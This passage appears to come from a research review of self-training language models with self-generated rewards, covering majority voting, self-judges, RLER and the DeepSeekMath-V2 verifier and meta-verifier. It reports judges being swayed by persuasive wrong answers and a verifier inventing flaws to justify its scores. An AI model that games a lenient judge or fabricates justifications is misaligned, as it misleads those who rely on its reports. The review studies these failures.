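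Suppose a model answers two problems ten times each. On the first, eight answers are right and agree, so the vote makes no mistakes. On the second, seven answers share the same error, two are right and one has a different error. The vote rewards the seven wrong answers but not the two right ones. Across both problems, noise is $9/20=0.45$ and coupling is 1. Half the answers are right, so the skew is $2/7-1=-0.71$.

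Tan and colleagues used answer keys to track the noise in the rewards, the direction of the errors, and coupling, which is how closely the rewards follow the model. With voted rewards, noise increased during training, the errors shifted towards rewarding wrong answers, and coupling stayed at its maximum. When the model judged its own answers, coupling was lower overall, but the rewards could still follow the model closely on wrong answers.

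The researchers then corrected some of the rewards in a voting experiment on arithmetic to see which errors mattered most. Final accuracy was 57.6% without corrections and 74.8% when they restored every missing reward for a right answer. Correcting just 30% of the rewards for wrong answers raised it slightly more, to 75.4%, and correcting all of them raised it to 96.0%. Wrongly rewarded answers may also have been more common, which would make correcting them more valuable. But when the researchers added artificial errors and held their total amount constant, rewarding wrong answers still did more harm than failing to reward right ones.

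RLER trains two or more models from the same starting point on different problems and pools their answers for the vote. The reward blends a strict majority verdict with each answer's share of the vote, with more weight on the majority verdict when the models are confident. RLER also limits how many answers from each side of a disagreement enter training, and merges the models into one at the end. When the pooled majority was wrong, this selection of answers reduced noise in the reward from 65.5% to 50.5%, so about half the reward was still wrong.

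The table shows the resulting accuracy of the models' answers, in percent.

| Source of reward | Arithmetic, Qwen 1.5B | Competition mathematics, Qwen 7B | Competition mathematics, Llama 8B | MMLU-Pro, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.5 | 25.7 | 13.5 | 48.7 |
| Self-judge | 48.3 | 13.4 | 10.9 | 52.8 |
| Majority vote | 57.4 | 33.0 | 14.1 | 54.1 |
| RLER | 71.5 | 37.5 | 16.2 | 55.1 |
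| Known correct answers | 93.2 | 38.9 | 17.3 | 56.4 |

The self-judge was the worst source of reward in all four settings, and in competition mathematics it left both models below their starting accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects, it helped. These scores measure the models' answers, so they don't show how accurate the judge was in each round.

RLER improved on a single model's votes, whereas the panel of three judges in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* remained easy to fool. One likely reason is that the judges read an answer and can be swayed by a persuasive argument for a wrong one, while RLER's models each solve the problem without seeing such an argument. RLER's models can still make the same mistake, especially since they start out identical.

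### Correcting the judge with outside labels

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that a model's ability to verify its own answers doesn't naturally improve as the model gets larger or better at generating answers. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' explanation of why their self-judge improved.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier directly to check mathematical proofs. A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, so mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier learned to predict those scores. It could predict a low score correctly while inventing the flaw that justified it. The researchers therefore also had experts rate its explanations, and used the ratings to train a meta-verifier to check whether the reported flaws were real. This raised the average quality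 of the explanations from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

When the model wrote proofs and assessed them in the same response, it tended to call them correct even where the separate verifier easily found errors. The researchers then rewarded it partly for how closely its assessments of its own proofs matched the verifier's. Each round started from the previous round's model, so proof writing and checking developed together.

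In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced the human ones. The verifier examined each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked any reports of flaws. A proof got a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of these reports and a full score if it confirmed none. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. They say the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks, but they don't publish the verifier's accuracy for each round.

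Experts also assessed the final model's best proofs, which scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult university competition. When the model didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. This is good evidence that a model can learn to judge its own work well, but not that unaided self-judgment improves, because the verifier and the meta-verifier both learned from experts before they began to produce their own labels.

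### What carries over to open-ended answers

Most responses to ordinary prompts, such as essays and advice, have no answer key, so researchers can't calculate the gap between the pass rate and true accuracy. Self-training could still select for the judge's mistakes, since this doesn't require a key, but the mathematics experiments don't show how large the effect would be.

The effect may be smaller for explanations than for sums. Clear writing is part of what makes an explanation good, though it doesn't make a sum correct, so a judge that responds to how an explanation reads is responding partly to real quality. The effect may also be smaller when the model is more accurate. In the experiment with the largest effect, the model answered only a fifth of the problems correctly. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* found no inflation on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where the model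 started with 89% accuracy.

The results apply most directly to factual claims within longer answers. If a fluent explanation includes the false claim that yeast gives off oxygen, the judge can miss the error because it may not check the claim, just as it can miss a wrong total in a tidy calculation.

The remedies are harder to apply to tasks like essay writing. Majority voting works only when answers can match, and two essays almost never do. A judge that writes its own essay first can't reject another just because it differs. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* suggests the judge could instead commit to a rubric or a set of tests before reading the answer, but leaves this for future work.
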